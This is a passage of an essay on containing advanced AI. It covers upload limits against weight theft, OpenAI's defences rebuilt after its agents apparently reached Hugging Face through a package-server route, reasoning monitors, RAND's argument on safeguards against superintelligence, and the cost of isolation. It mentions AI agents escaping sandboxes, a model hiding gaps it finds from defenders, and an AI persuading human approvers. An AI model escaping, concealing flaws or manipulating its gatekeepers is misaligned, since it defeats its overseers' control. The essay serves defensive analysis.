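A bandwidth limit is attractive because it doesn't depend on outwitting the AI. Even a more intelligent AI cannot send more data than the link can carry, although Turchin warns that an AI might first compress itself into a smaller program.

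An upload limit has to cover every link out of the machines that hold the weights, and it has to run on equipment that those machines cannot control. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* argues for limiting the total data that inference servers upload. If this proved workable, it would protect the weights even from an attacker with full control of those servers. Thiergart and colleagues would build the limit into hardware at the edge of each weight enclave, so that it would work even if nobody noticed the attempt. In the hosted layout, a limit on an agent's sandbox would be in the wrong place, because the weights are not there.

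The limit also can't be lower than the rate at which the company needs to send data, as Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues explain in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*. Ten kilobits per second carries about 1,250 characters of plain text a second. If a model writes about 200 characters a second for each user, that would serve six people at once, and one megabit per second would serve about 600. A popular service sends far more. Half a billion replies of 2,000 characters each would add up to a terabyte. The paper suggests compressing the text, which would let the company send the same replies under a lower limit.

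Thiergart and colleagues suggest other ways to save capacity, such as removing the model's reasoning from its replies before they leave the enclave, or sending out only a plan for an experiment and having a less capable model outside carry it out. If the reasoning is removed, any monitor that reads it has to run inside the enclave. In setting their limit, they assume the weights are much larger than the necessary output, and they say companies need other controls where this is not true. Transfers too large for the limit, such as those between enclaves, have to travel on encrypted drives, which brings back the problem of people carrying data across an air gap.

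Anthropic described its limits on data leaving its systems in May 2025, when it introduced stricter protections for its models. At that stage the limits worked together with monitoring, so that unusual traffic could reveal an attempt to steal weights and security systems could block it. The company expected the limits eventually to become so low that even an attacker who had broken into much of its network would find it very difficult to get the weights out before someone noticed. It also found that to set the limits, it had to learn what data was leaving its systems and why. In its report, Anthropic presents the stricter protections as a defence against attackers other than governments.

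A limit of this kind doesn't contain weights that are already public, because an outside computer can download them. It also doesn't affect self-study, since no data has to leave.

Stronger isolation also does little to protect know-how. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) examines the techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems, which it calls "far harder to contain" than weights. This knowledge is spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, and some of it can get out in a brief conversation. An AI that works inside the company might use the same knowledge to study its own design. Hiding that knowledge from an agent that reads the company's code and messages all day would be difficult for similar reasons.

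### OpenAI's redesign

After its agents reached Hugging Face, OpenAI rebuilt the defences around its research systems on the principle that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust". The new design assumes that an attacker could take over any one task, service or machine, including through undiscovered flaws. Several independent controls are meant to stand between the compromised part and everything else.

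OpenAI now requires high-risk code written by models to run inside virtual machines. Network controls surround each sandbox, and a separate set surrounds the cluster of computers it runs on. Technical controls are meant to prevent a sandbox from changing its own network limits. High-risk tasks are not allowed to reach the internet directly or through another service, although some can use a service that supplies stored copies of web pages. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the other services that sandboxes can contact.

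This deals with the central mistake of the old design, the indirect route through the package server. OpenAI says it aims to leave few or no routes out, even for an agent that controls a whole cluster. There is so far no public test of whether the company has met this demanding aim.

OpenAI warns that security also weakens over time, since several harmless-looking changes can combine to open a gap. It therefore plans to have its own models attack the defences regularly, which should find many mistakes that people would miss. But the attacking model may overlook the same flaws as the model that built or checked the defences, and a model trying to escape would have a reason not to report a gap it found.

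Much of the plan concerns monitoring and training rather than isolation. OpenAI is expanding the software that reads models' reasoning and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity. Staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that an urgent alert is false. The company is also changing how it trains models to make them less likely to exploit weaknesses in their tasks. Its list of behaviour to watch for includes moving data out and getting round safeguards, but an agent studying its own design would not set off an alarm unless it also did one of these things.

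### RAND's hypothesis about superintelligence

OpenAI's plan is for the models it has now or expects soon. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, a summary of their report, RAND researchers Vermeer and Heitzenrater hypothesise that reliable safeguards against a superintelligence are feasible, though they don't expect perfect defence. They argue that even a superintelligence would have to obey the limits of computation, information theory and physics, so engineers can build defences on those limits.

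The paper's example is a secret message between two people, Alice and Bob, which an AI called AIvan tries to intercept. As AIvan becomes more capable, eventually able to discover new physics, the defenders add protections. They take their keys offline, shield their equipment and switch to codes designed to resist quantum computers. Finally they use a one-time pad, a random key as long as the message and used only once. Mathematicians have proved that a message encrypted this way reveals only its length to anyone without the key, however intelligent the eavesdropper is.

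The AI could still target the people who have the key. Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply that persuasion is uncertain and risks exposing the attempt, and that systems can require several people to approve an action. Requiring several approvers is a reasonable answer to the AI-box games, which had a single gatekeeper, but it works less well if the AI can give all the approvers the same convincing reason.

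Critics object that people have already defeated several of the safeguards RAND relies on, as in the Stuxnet attack. This is a good argument against trusting any one safeguard, but RAND claims only that layers of them can raise an attacker's costs and the chance of detection. Another objection is that RAND's approach requires engineers to keep reassessing their defences, which might take years, while an AI's abilities could grow much faster.

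In the example, AIvan is also outside the system, so Alice and Bob can protect their message by refusing to tell it anything. A box has to contain an AI while it does useful work, which requires its operators to give it some information. The hypothesis is therefore more promising for protecting weights or infrastructure than for safely using a superintelligence.

### What a sealed system cannot be used for

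*Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes an extreme case in which developers bury the computers under a dozen metres of concrete and let nobody near them. The page calls such an AI "safe, but useless", which is the simplest form of the usefulness dilemma.

Less extreme isolation also rules out many uses. An AI behind an air gap cannot answer customers over the internet, look up today's news, send emails or manage a company's online services. Its operators have to carry in every software update, so known flaws may go unfixed for longer. Turchin thinks a very well isolated AI could solve only abstract mathematical problems.

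An isolated AI would probably still be useful. It can write and test software if its operators supply stored copies of the packages it needs, and it can analyse any data they bring in. Thiergart and colleagues expect the most advanced models to create more value through internal research than by serving customers. If so, a company could keep its best model isolated and still profit from it. However, people would eventually use the results outside, and isolation does not make those results safe.

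Babcock and colleagues divided containment into three grades by cost. Light containment, such as firewalls and virtual machines, is cheap and convenient. Medium containment may require special hardware or constant supervision. Heavy containment includes measures such as allowing only a few yes-or-no answers. They predicted that responsible developers would accept modest costs, but heavy containment would make a company fall behind its competitors. A later developer might also break something important to get around an inconvenient restriction.

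*If Anyone Builds It* predicts that developers won't keep AI isolated, because they make money by connecting models to the web and to people's email and calendars, and a company that refused would fall behind a more reckless one. Recent events mostly support this. Even after the breach, OpenAI kept a web service for some tasks and allowed live access for lower-risk ones if staff approved each case. But it also removed connections that its researchers had found useful, so companies will accept some inconvenience once they have seen what can go wrong.

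Stronger isolation would cost more. Turchin estimates that his full scheme could take hundreds or even thousands of people years to build and cost billions of dollars, and new kinds of AI might have made it obsolete by then. The group behind the SL5 draft wants companies to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and stresses that they have to start on buildings and hardware years in advance. A company that waits for a serious incident before starting will be without them for some time.

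One company's caution also doesn't slow the others, and Turchin points out that effective boxing could give an advantage to projects that care less about safety. He thinks a complex box would make more sense if countries developed advanced AI together in one long project, modelled on the European physics laboratory CERN, because the project would then have no competitors.
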